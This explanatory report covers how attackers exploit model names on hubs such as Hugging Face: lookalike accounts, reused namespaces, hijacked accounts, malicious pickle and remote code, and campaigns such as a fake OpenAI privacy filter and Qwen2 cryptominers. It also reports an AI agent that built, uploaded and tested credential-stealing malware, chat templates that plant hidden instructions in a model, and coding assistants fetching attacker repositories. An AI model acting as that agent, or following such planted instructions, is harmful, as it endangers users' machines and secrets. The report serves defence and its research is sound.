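# Typosquatting, namespace reuse and hijacking of AI model repositories

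## How does a model's name decide what gets downloaded and run?

Typosquatting, namespace reuse and account hijacking are three ways of getting a computer to load an attacker's files in place of the AI model its user wanted. They work because programs fetch openly published models from a public site, usually supplying only the model's name. A published model is a bundle of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. A small configuration file describes how the weights fit together, and the bundle usually includes documentation and sometimes Python code. The developer uploads the bundle to a model hub, a site where anyone can publish and download models.

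*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five model hubs. Hugging Face's hub had the most models, 2.1 million, followed by OpenCSG with 192,556. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes its hub as a collection of git repositories. Git is a tool programmers use to keep every past version of a project, and a repository is the versioned folder that holds one model.

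A repository's name has two parts, as in deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1. The first part is the namespace, which is the personal or organizational account that owns the repository. Only the account's holder, or a member with write permission, can publish under it. The owner can choose any name for the second part.

Two accounts cannot have the same name at the same time, according to *Model Namespace Reuse* by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries*, by Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), examined Hugging Face and five registries, the public indexes from which tools install software packages by name. On all six, names are first come, first served, so an attacker can claim any name that nobody holds. The name meta-llama refers to Meta only because Meta registered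 it and has kept it.

The hub has more than three million such names. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on the hub on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed a similar number, 3,192,960, in autumn 2026. The total was 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million after seven months, according to Hugging Face figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The hub gained about two million repositories, including datasets and demo apps, in the first ten months of 2026, as the Chinese portal 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). That is more than 6,000 a day, too many to review by hand.

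Most of these repositories hardly matter to an attacker, though. In the summer figures, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories, roughly 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. An attacker who wants many victims has to use a name close to one of those 44,000, which are far easier to monitor than all three million.

### One load, step by step

Saraf and Balassiano invented a model to explain their attack, and the same example can explain all the attacks here. An organization called DentalAI publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. A programmer at a clinic wants to use it and writes one line of Python that calls `from_pretrained`, the loading function of Hugging Face's Transformers library, with the text "DentalAI/toothfAIry". Nothing else in the line identifies the model.

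1. The library turns the name into a web address for each file it needs. Hugging Face builds the address from the hub's domain, the owner, the model, the word "resolve", a version and the file name. For files above a few megabytes the address can lead on to a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies close to users.

2. The hub looks up the name. If the repository is there, the hub sends the file. If the owner has renamed the repository or moved it to another organization (which Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* permits to people with the right permissions on both sides), the hub answers with a redirect to the new name, and the library follows it without any action from the programmer. If there is nothing under the name, the load fails with the familiar 404 error.

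3. The library needs to know which version to take. Git's word for this is a revision, and there are several ways to specify one. A branch, such as `main`, moves forward with every upload. A tag marks a release, but the owner can delete it and create it again somewhere else. A commit hash is a 40-character fingerprint that git computes from the files and their history, so it can only ever mean one state of the repository. The clinic's line gives no revision, and in that case, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the library takes the latest version of `main`.

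4. The library saves the files in a cache, a folder on the clinic's own disk. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* sets out the layout. The model gets a folder called models--DentalAI--toothfAIry. In it, a small text file called `main` records the commit hash that `main` pointed to at the time, a snapshot folder bears that hash as its name, and the entries in the snapshot are links to the stored files. Other software uses the same layout, including llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers.

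5. The library reads the configuration file, picks the matching model class, builds the model with random weights and overwrites those with the downloaded ones. The model is now in memory, and the clinic can start feeding it X-rays.

The cache provides little protection, even though it keeps the files on disk after the first download. When a program downloads from `main` again and `main` has moved, the library fetches the new files and updates the recorded hash. An unchanged script can therefore run different files from one day to the next. This is mostly useful because it delivers bug fixes, but it also delivers anything else the current holder of the name uploads. The cache folder is named after the model alone, so if DentalAI/toothfAIry changed hands, the new owner's files would be stored as another snapshot in the same folder as the old ones. The cache also labels each stored file with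 a hash of its contents, but that hash comes from the hub. It can be used to check that a file arrived intact, but not who uploaded it.

### When loading a model runs code

The harm an attacker can do depends on what the files contain, and their format matters a good deal. PyTorch, the software that most of these models use, traditionally stored weights with pickle, Python's general tool for saving objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can import a Python function and call it. If that function executes text as code, opening the file runs any code the attacker put in it. The hub scans uploaded pickle files and lists their imports, but Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof.

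The safer format is safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Hugging Face's *Loading models* says that Transformers uses safetensors files if they are available. The "if" leaves the choice of format with the publisher, who may be the attacker. (PyTorch has since narrowed the gap from its own side: from version 2.6 its loading function by default accepts only weights and a short list of plain data types.)

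A developer who invents a new model architecture has to ship the Python code that implements it along with the weights. To load such models, Transformers has a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the repository's Python files run on the user's machine with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues, who use DeepSeek-R1 as one example, found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. That share probably understates the exposure, because it counts popular and abandoned repositories equally and leaves out pickle files.

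Leaving trust_remote_code off has not always prevented remote code from running. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), in versions of Transformers before 5.3.0, a crafted configuration file could name a second repository on the hub. The library would then download and run code from that repository, which the user had not named, regardless of the setting.

A repository's documentation can also include instructions to run a setup script. No file format or library setting protects against this, because users run the script themselves.

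GGUF is the usual format for running compressed language models on a laptop. A GGUF file contains the weights and settings, including the chat template, a small program that formats each user message into the exact text the model reads. Düzgün found templates on the hub that add instructions which never appear in the chat window. One makes the model begin each answer with a command for the user to copy and run. The weights in such a file can be identical to the official ones, so comparing them would not reveal the added instructions.

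An attacker can also alter a model's weights without adding any code. A version of toothfAIry with slightly different weights might miss cavities, and a scanner that searches for malicious code would not detect the change. Saraf and Balassiano list incorrect diagnoses among the possible results of their attack. The example is hypothetical (they planted code in their own demonstrations), but the loading process would not prevent it, because it accepts any weights of the right shape.

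### Three ways the name can fail

Suppose now that an attacker wants the clinic to load a doctored toothfAIry.

In typosquatting, the attacker gives the clinic a wrong name to use. Only DentalAI can publish under its own name, so the attacker registers another account, say DentalAI-org, and uploads a model there. The second half of the name can be an exact copy. Two-part names give an impostor more room than one-part names because either half can be faked. Jiang and colleagues give the example of facebook-llama standing in for meta-llama, which contains no typing error and sounds plausible to anyone who remembers Meta's old name. Once the programmer has copied the wrong name from a search result or a tutorial, the software works as designed and loads the attacker's model.

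In the second case, the clinic has the right name, but the name has a new owner. DentalAI merges with a competitor and deletes its account. When Saraf and Balassiano tested this in 2025, anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry. This is namespace reuse, and it doesn't require a mistake by the programmer, whose line of Python was correct when written and has not changed since.

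An attacker might also upload files through an account that DentalAI still owns, by stealing a member's password or access token (a secret string that lets a program upload as the account), or by breaking into the system that builds and publishes DentalAI's releases. The doctored files then appear on `main` under DentalAI's real name. Siddiq and colleagues include this attack in their threat model and expect the developer's reputation to make it more dangerous, since people are more willing to turn on `trust_remote_code` for a publisher they know.

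Researchers have mostly studied these failures apart from one another. Jiang and colleagues explicitly exclude the compromise of existing packages from their work on lookalike names. Siddiq and colleagues consider a malicious copy, a hijacked account and tampering in transit, but not a name that passes to a stranger. The defences don't line up neatly either:

| Check by the clinic | Lookalike name | Right name, new owner | Right owner, hijacked account |
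| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the name with the link on DentalAI's own website | Catches it | Misses it, the names are identical | Misses it |
| Find out who holds the account and since when | Usually catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Request a commit hash recorded before the attack | No help if the hash came from the lookalike | Catches it | Catches it |
| Verify the upload's signature against a key known to be DentalAI's | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it unless the attacker has the key too |
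| Scan the files for malicious code | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The third row, revision pinning, does well because git computes the hash from the files' contents, so a new owner or a hijacker can't give different files the old hash. The clinic either gets the original files or the load fails, which is much better than loading doctored files. The drawback is that the clinic also stops receiving genuine fixes until somebody checks a newer version and changes the hash. Hugging Face's loading guide recommends pinning as an extra precaution for models that bring their own code, but the default is still the latest version.

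Signatures offer less protection in practice than the table suggests. A developer can sign each upload with a private cryptographic key, but Hugging Face says this guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. To check a signature, the clinic would first need to get DentalAI's public key from a source more reliable than the account it is checking. The ordinary one-line load does not check signatures, so a user who wants that check has to run it separately.

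## How can a stranger's organization pass for a major AI developer?

Impersonating a developer on a model hub takes no technical skill. The attacker opens an account, turns it into an organization (a shared account for a team) and fills in a profile. Adrian Wood, a security tester who blogs as 5stars217 (2023), did this on Hugging Face in the names of several companies that had no account there.

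According to Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), an account consists of a username, a full name and optional details such as an avatar. The account holder enters the full name and picture, so an impostor can use the developer's real name and logo. Anyone can also copy the model card, which is the documentation page visitors see first, and reuse the part of the repository's name after the slash. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the card of OpenAI's privacy-filter model word for word, and its repository reached Hugging Face's trending list, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*.

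An impostor can copy everything except a username the developer has already registered. Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who creates an organization's account declares that they have the authority to act for it, which gives Hugging Face grounds to remove an impostor afterwards. This declaration didn't stop Wood from creating the organizations, because he didn't need an email address at the companies.

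Other sites have similar rules. GitHub, the largest host of source code, forbids deceptively similar usernames but adds that a similar name is not necessarily impersonation. Under its trademark policy, even a username identical to a registered trademark does not by itself break the rules. This is reasonable, since many people share a name with a company, but it means someone has to look at what an account does before removing it.

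### Five naming tricks

Most lookalike names use one of these tricks, or a combination of them:

| Trick | Genuine name | Lookalike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | EleutherAI | EleuterAI |
| Characters that look alike | deepseek-ai | deepseek-al |
| Added words | amazon | amazon-aws |
| Changed punctuation | meta-llama | metallama |
| Right brand, wrong account | openai/privacy-filter | Open-OSS/privacy-filter |

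The misspelling comes from a real case in 2023, when researchers altered a language model to give a false answer and published it under an account name that dropped one letter from EleutherAI, the group that made the original model. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed the exercise, according to a case record on PromptRiskDB. Wood gives amazon-aws as an example of a name someone might register. The deepseek-al and metallama entries are invented examples.

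The name deepseek-al ends in a lowercase L where deepseek-ai ends in an i. Software treats the two letters as different characters, so this trick only works on a person reading the name. Wood thought Hugging Face's font made the trick easier, because characters such as 1 and l look similar in it.

Added words are harder to catch, even for a careful reader, because the genuine names follow no convention. Meta publishes its Llama models as meta-llama and many older ones as facebook, while Alibaba publishes its Qwen models as Qwen. Someone who knows only the company's name can't work out which account is real. New developers also keep appearing, so an unfamiliar account name is normal on a model hub. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) argues that squatting can be riskier for models than for ordinary software packages, because every new state-of-the-art model opens new niches.

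An impostor can also use a company's correctly spelled brand as the first half of a repository's name if the company never registered it. Comparing spellings would not reveal this, because there is no genuine account to compare with. Wood's fake organizations used this method.

### Employees who joined a fake employer

Wood tested companies' defences through red-team exercises and bug bounties, in which companies allow or reward attacks that expose their weaknesses. He had planned to upload malicious models to his fake organizations, counting on people to trust the brand and load them. Software and machine learning engineers from the real companies soon began asking to join. They had found an organization on the hub with their employer's name and assumed it was genuine.

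Wood let the employees into the organization. As its administrator, he could see whatever they uploaded, including private models, and change the files. This is worse than a lookalike that relies on downloads, because the employees bring models their company already uses and the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to try a new one.

A follow-up, *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024), describes a more active version, in which the owner of the fake organization enters the email addresses of a company's staff and Hugging Face sends each person an invitation. The email looks official because it comes from Hugging Face. Wood called fake organizations the most effective way he had found to get malicious models in front of people. He suggested that invitations should come from the address of the user who sends them.

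He says this happened repeatedly with different organizations, but gives no count of the companies or employees. His account is good evidence that the trick works on real engineers, but not of what share of them would fall for it. Detection did not always end the attack. One target's security team noticed a program he had planted through a model, but the investigator suggested that ordinary model training might explain its behaviour.

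### Squatted company names

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, from 2024, shows that strangers had registered organizations on Hugging Face under company names, including Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Protect AI, which sells a model scanner, found them while evaluating more than 500,000 models on the site. Several of the organizations hosted malicious code, and Protect AI describes two repositories in detail.

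The repository alshaya/mobilenet was presented as coming from the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. It held a pickle file with hidden code. Opening the file ran the code, which collected the machine's environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to an outside server. Hugging Face's scan of the file raised no warning.

The other repository, facebook-llama/custom_code, imitated Meta's account. It contained three Python files that ran if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. They made the user's machine contact webhook.site, a public service that logs incoming web requests.

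These may have been the work of security testers rather than criminals. A request to a logging service proves that the code ran and does little else, which is just what a tester needs. In his 2023 post, Wood told bounty hunters that collecting environment variables was enough to prove they could steal secrets. The following year he guessed that most of the malicious packages then on Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and red teamers. Leaked keys are a problem for their owner whoever collected them, but we can't assume that every malicious organization was run by criminals.

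### How many lookalikes are there?

*Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, Internetware 2025) provides the first large count. It compares the hub's model names with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and its dataset names with those of the 100 most trending datasets. It also looks for squatting among organizations. The last column below converts the paper's percentages into counts.

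| | Names examined | Squatting cases | Share judged suspicious or malicious | Number implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% | about 164 |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, from a sample | about 264 |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% | about 15 |

The organization figure is approximate. 4.8% of 302 is 14.5, and no whole number out of 302 rounds to 4.8%, so the researchers probably judged a subset or used a slightly different total. Either way, the rate is roughly one organization in 8,500.

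The percentages are hard to compare because the researchers used a different standard for each category. They looked for suspicious and harmful characteristics in models and for signs of intentional impersonation in datasets, but they required explicit malicious intent for organizations. A dataset account that copies a famous name and contains nothing dangerous could meet the standard for datasets without meeting the one for organizations. So the percentages aren't evidence that datasets attract more attackers than organizations do.

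The study probably misses many lookalikes. It compares names only with the top 100, so it can't find imitations of the rest of the roughly 44,000 repositories that receive almost all of the hub's downloads. It would also have trouble with a name like alshaya, which resembles no popular account. The hub now has about three times as many models as the study examined.

Most of the 302 organizations may be harmless. A fan may open an account for a favourite lab, or two small companies may have similar names. A team inside a large company might start an organization without telling head office, which would help explain why Wood's engineers found his fakes so plausible.

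Another innocent explanation is defensive registration, where somebody takes a risky name so that an attacker can't. To outsiders, a defender who holds somebody else's name looks the same as a squatter who hasn't uploaded anything yet. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx claimed several account names defensively while preparing *AI Model Confusion*. They reported the names to Hugging Face, which locked one of the accounts for violating its terms and later restored it.

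### How a wrong name gets into a program

Typosquatting is named for typing errors, which can be enough to make someone install a stranger's code. In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher uploaded packages with slightly misspelled names to three software registries for his bachelor's thesis. The packages reached more than 17,000 machines, and about half of those ran his code with administrator rights, according to *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025).

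Typing errors probably matter less for models, because few people type something like deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1 by hand. The machine learning engineers Wood interviewed said they search the hub for a model that suits their task, skim its card, download it and try it out. They have little time to look into who published it. This helps an impostor, who controls what the card says.

People also copy names from tutorials and sample code, so a wrong name spreads to everyone who uses the same text. Checkmarx found a version of this in which the original author never meant to name a hub account.

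This happens because `from_pretrained`, the usual loading function, accepts either a name on the hub or a path to a folder on the user's own disk. Suppose a developer keeps a model in a folder called checkpoints, writes "checkpoints/some-model" in the code, and publishes the code without the folder. The code works on the developer's machine because the folder exists there. On another user's machine, the library doesn't find the folder, so it tries to download a model called some-model from a hub account called checkpoints, and whoever owns that account controls what the user receives.

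Checkmarx researchers found a name that nobody owned in official sample code from a Fortune 500 company, and registered it. They showed that running the sample, which turned on `trust_remote_code`, could execute an attacker's code. The company fixed the sample within a day. Code from a Fortune 100 company had the same problem with a folder called `outputs`. Other users already held names such as `pretrained`, `output` and `tmp`, although Checkmarx saw no malicious activity from them.

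The mistake is exploitable only if the path has exactly two parts, does not begin with "./" or "/", and contains only characters that the hub allows in usernames (an underscore rules it out). Developers can prevent this by starting the path with "./" or by setting `local_files_only`, which tells the library not to use the hub.

### Names that language models invent

Programmers now get much of their code from language models, which sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers one of these names and waits for programmers to install the package.

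*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often language models invent package names. Churilov gave five models the same programming questions that Spracklen and colleagues had given to 2024 models, and collected 199,840 answers in April 2026. In November he checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, compared with 2024 averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Commercial models have therefore improved only slightly. Open models seem to have caught up, but the new test included only one, DeepSeek V3.2.

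All five models invented 104 of the same names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several AI companies at once, although the registries' rules put some of the names out of reach. (Churilov had earlier reported 127 shared names and higher rates. He corrected them after finding, among other errors, that he had counted the correct module names of some real packages.)

About six months later, only 25 of 2,282 names the models had invented were registered, and at least one of those packages had carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

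These rates come from ordinary questions. Answers are much worse when the user already believes that a nonexistent package is real. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 language models treated dotenv-vault-lite as real when asked for help with it, although it is not on the JavaScript registry. MiniMax-M3 attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, and a made-up publisher is especially unhelpful because it removes the reader's reason to check.

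People can copy an invented name from documentation without asking a language model. The security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under one such name, huggingface-cli. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and an Alibaba research project included it in its installation instructions.

Unlike package names, though, model names must include an owner. The closest test of whether language models get the owner right is on GitHub, where names also take the form owner/name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the name of a code repository without its owner and asked for the command to download it. The models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time for five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular ones from 2025. For one of those ten, VoxCPM, which holds the code for a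 speech model, the error rate ranged from 23% to 100% depending on the language model.

In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the language model named an owner whose username nobody had registered. Often it had used the repository's name as the username, as in deeptutor/deeptutor. An attacker can predict such usernames without running any experiments. Spira and colleagues registered the account librepods, the name of someone else's popular project, and asked six coding assistants to download the project. The assistants downloaded the researchers' version in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts.

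Web search prevents most of these wrong downloads. In one set of tests with the assistant Cursor CLI, 93.4% of downloads were correct when the assistant searched first, compared with 4 out of 442 when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of cases, and whether it did so depended on the language model and the wording of the request.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for model names on Hugging Face. Spira and colleagues list the hub as a possible target but did not test it. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came close in *Gorilla*, where they asked language models to write code that loads a suitable AI model from one of three hubs. Without documentation to consult, GPT-4 invented 36.55% of its calls for TorchHub and 78.65% for TensorFlow Hub. For Hugging Face, they had only a partial list of models, so they checked whether the answer fell in the right category,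 such as image classification, but not whether the model name was real.

The GitHub results suggest that the risk on Hugging Face is small for long-established accounts and much larger for developers who appeared after the language model's training ended. For the dental model in the earlier example, the most likely wrong guess would be toothfAIry/toothfAIry, and an attacker could register that account on the day the real model came out.

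## How have attackers used the names of well-known models to spread malware?

In May 2026, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied OpenAI's model card, and its files stole passwords and cryptocurrency from people who followed the instructions on the page. Security testing doesn't explain this attack, though testers may have run many of the malicious accounts that Protect AI described in 2024.

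### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released the real model, openai/privacy-filter, in late April 2026. It finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). People who want such a tool usually have sensitive text to process, so their computers are worth breaking into. The account name Open-OSS may also have seemed legitimate to anyone who knew gpt-oss, OpenAI's earlier family of open models.

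HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, published the fullest account of the attack, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake model card kept the link to OpenAI's PDF documentation, so a reader who followed it to check the model would have reached a genuine document.

The instructions differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. Many legitimate projects include a setup script, so this probably didn't look suspicious. It also meant the attackers didn't have to hide code in a pickle file or persuade anyone to turn on `trust_remote_code`.

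On a Windows machine, the attack then went through these stages:

1. The script put on a show. It defined a dummy model, generated some artificial data and printed fake training progress, so that it looked like an ordinary loading program.

2. A function whose name suggested a check for damaged files fetched a command from a public website for sharing snippets of text. The script ran this command in a hidden window and suppressed any error messages.

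3. The command downloaded a second script, which asked Windows for administrator rights. It fetched the final program and told Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore it. Then it created a scheduled task with a name resembling that of the Edge browser's updater, used the task to start the program with the highest privileges, and deleted the task seconds later.

4. The final program, which was only about one megabyte in size, collected the victim's data and sent it to a server.

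The second stage worked only on Windows. On a Mac or Linux machine it failed silently, and the user saw only the fake training progress.

Because the command sat on an outside website, the attackers could change the malware without touching the repository. Anyone inspecting the repository would have found a short script that fetched some text, and its git history would have shown no change when the malware changed. (Pinning a commit hash would not have helped either, because the harmful part was never in the repository.)

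The program took saved passwords and cookies from Chrome, Firefox and related browsers, along with Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of file-transfer programs. It also took a screenshot of every monitor. Some cookies keep a user logged in to a website, so a thief who copies one can often get into the account without the password or the code that the site sends to the user's phone.

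HiddenLayer therefore advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it. Victims also had to replace every password and key stored on the machine and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet.

HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May. By then it was first on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes gained in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated both figures. Nearly all the likes came from accounts with names that looked auto-generated. HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it for breaking the site's terms of service.

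The number of people who lost data is unknown. It can't be worked out from the download count, even if some of the downloads were real, because the files did nothing until someone ran them.

### Six earlier repositories

Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed an account called anthfu. HiddenLayer found that anthfu had uploaded six repositories on 24 April, about two weeks before the discovery. Their loading script was nearly identical to the fake Privacy Filter's and fetched its command from the same web page. The same operator was very likely behind both, since whoever controlled that page controlled what both sets of victims ran.

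The anthfu repositories were disguised differently. One had the plain name of a developer's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the other five had GGUF in their names, as compressed copies usually do. One of these five was presented as an "uncensored" version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and another as a version of Qwen3.6 trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 found that other attackers had put malware inside actual GGUF files.

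Hobbyists often publish models like these under their own usernames. A user looking for one doesn't expect to find it in Google's or Alibaba's account, so an unfamiliar name such as anthfu raises no suspicion. Unlike Open-OSS, which had to pass for OpenAI, anthfu only had to look like a hobbyist's account.

The dates also suggest that the attackers built their malware before they chose to impersonate Privacy Filter. They had a working script by 24 April and used it under six other names. When OpenAI's release attracted attention, they needed only a new account, a copied model card and some fake popularity. Preparing an attack in advance and choosing the name last takes little effort and lets attackers react to a release within days.

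HiddenLayer also found a possible connection to a larger operation. On 26 April, the server that distributed the malware also hosted a program that contacted a control server already known from an attack on npm, the JavaScript registry. In that attack, a package called trevlo installed ValleyRAT, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. According to The Hacker News, security researchers attribute ValleyRAT only to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group.

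This is weak evidence that Silver Fox made the fake Privacy Filter, because criminals rent servers and buy services from one another, and the program that stole the passwords was not ValleyRAT. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are possibly linked.

### Miners posing as small Qwen2 models

The next large campaign began in September 2026 and used hidden cryptocurrency miners to steal computing power. These programs earn digital coins by performing calculations, while the machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. Antipov (2026) summarizes the company's findings for the Russian news site SecurityLab in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

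The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models that Alibaba released in June 2024. The attacker hoped to reach people who run models on their own servers with Xinference or GPUStack, two programs that make models available to many users at once. These servers have powerful graphics cards.

The attacker chose to mine Pearl, a coin especially well suited to graphics cards that run language models. The cards mine it by multiplying matrices, large grids of numbers, which is also most of what they do when they run a model. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) reports a study's estimate that by June the Pearl network was using computing power equivalent to 320,000 gaming cards of an older high-end type. An attacker who mines on other people's cards doesn't pay for them and keeps all of the earnings.

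The infection relied on the `trust_remote_code` setting. If the server's operator had turned it on, the malicious Python code ran before the server loaded any model. The attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in the software.

The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. It also deleted other miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can run commands. Removing the miner from such a server would have left the attacker's access in place, so operators also had to look for a back door and replace any passwords and keys accessible from the server.

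Pluto Security caught the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the associated accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many companies run such software, and take over the host server.

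The takedown therefore set the attacker back little more than a few days. New accounts are free, and the attacker could put the same malicious script in a new repository. When SecurityLab published its story on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy from another account was still available. A hub can easily find exact copies because it already computes a fingerprint of each stored file, but changing one character of the script produces a new fingerprint.

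The scanners on Hugging Face did not flag the attack. Those from Protect AI and JFrog, another software security company, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the attacker used neither and put the harmful part in ordinary Python source code. Detecting it would have required analyzing what the code would do when it ran, and model repositories contain a lot of legitimate Python that downloads files and starts other programs.

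The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny alone had 28,412, which leaves an average of roughly 120 for each of the others. Pluto Security warns that a download does not necessarily mean a server was infected.

The attacker's earnings suggest a much smaller number of victims. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet received about $5,000. At an assumed 20 cents an hour per hijacked graphics card, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 35 cards running for a month. The real rate could be several times higher or lower, and the attacker may have had other wallets, but $5,000 still seems too little for tens of thousands of servers.

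Pluto Security directly observed nine victim machines, apparently all in one cluster. They started mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The researchers have not identified the attacker, but they think the attacker speaks Chinese, based on comments in the code, the use of Alibaba's cloud and the hours of activity.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the second known case that year of malware using Qwen2's name. The repository, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, was presented as a Qwen2 model but held only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. When its discoverers reported it on 30 March, it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had found no issue, and the rest had not yet scanned it. The account name contains the word "testing",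 so the repository may have been an experiment.

### A fake Llama published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, supposedly an adjusted version of one of Meta's small language models. It was malware that stole credentials, and JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's investigation in detail.

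The agent was part of ARTEX, an open-source system released in July 2026 that carries out a whole break-in with little human help. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, explains that ARTEX coordinates several agents but is not itself a language model. The person running it chooses which model the agents use. Attackers had already used ARTEX against South Korean financial companies that autumn.

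The fake Llama could infect users in three ways. Its configuration file directed the Transformers library to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same malware. The chat template also included code meant to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs it. Up-to-date versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the last two methods by default, but some other programs that serve models run chat templates without that restriction.

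Once running, the malware collected environment variables and the credentials that programs use to identify themselves within a company's server cluster. It then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository, using an access token included in the malware. Model servers regularly exchange data with Hugging Face, so a security team watching for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen nothing unusual. A company can prevent such uploads by allowing its servers to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

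Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine. The malware worked and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, from which JFrog learned that ARTEX was involved. The same system was also running a phishing server.

The agent, or whoever was directing it, then created nine malformed repositories to see how one component of the loading software would react. Five hours after the first model appeared, the same account, under a different username, uploaded mistral-7b-utterance, which borrowed the name of a model from the French company Mistral. This version had no weights or pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The malware now searched for files and settings that seemed to belong to one specific model-serving system, so the attacker may have had a particular target.

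Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine were the tests, two were the fake models and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A competent human could have done everything in this attack, and running a password stealer on your own computer is a beginner's mistake. The agent reduces the labour involved. In an afternoon, it produced a fake, tested it, probed the loading software and released a version that drew no warning. An attacker who can repeat that under many names doesn't need any single fake to stay online for long.

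Vehent argues that closing attackers' accounts with AI companies no longer works, because ARTEX can run on openly available models on the attacker's own hardware. This agent used GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model, through a company that resells access. That access could have been cut off, though the operator could presumably have switched to another model.

### Earlier fakes of DeepSeek

Attackers had tried the same idea almost two years before on PyPI, the Python package registry. On 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, somebody uploaded packages called deepseeek and deepseekai. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found that they posed as tools for using DeepSeek and sent the user's environment variables to the attacker. PyPI removed them the same day, after 222 downloads.

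The extra letter in deepseeek could catch users who mistyped "deepseek", while deepseekai is a plausible name for a package. The theft happened when the user ran the command that came with either package, not during installation.

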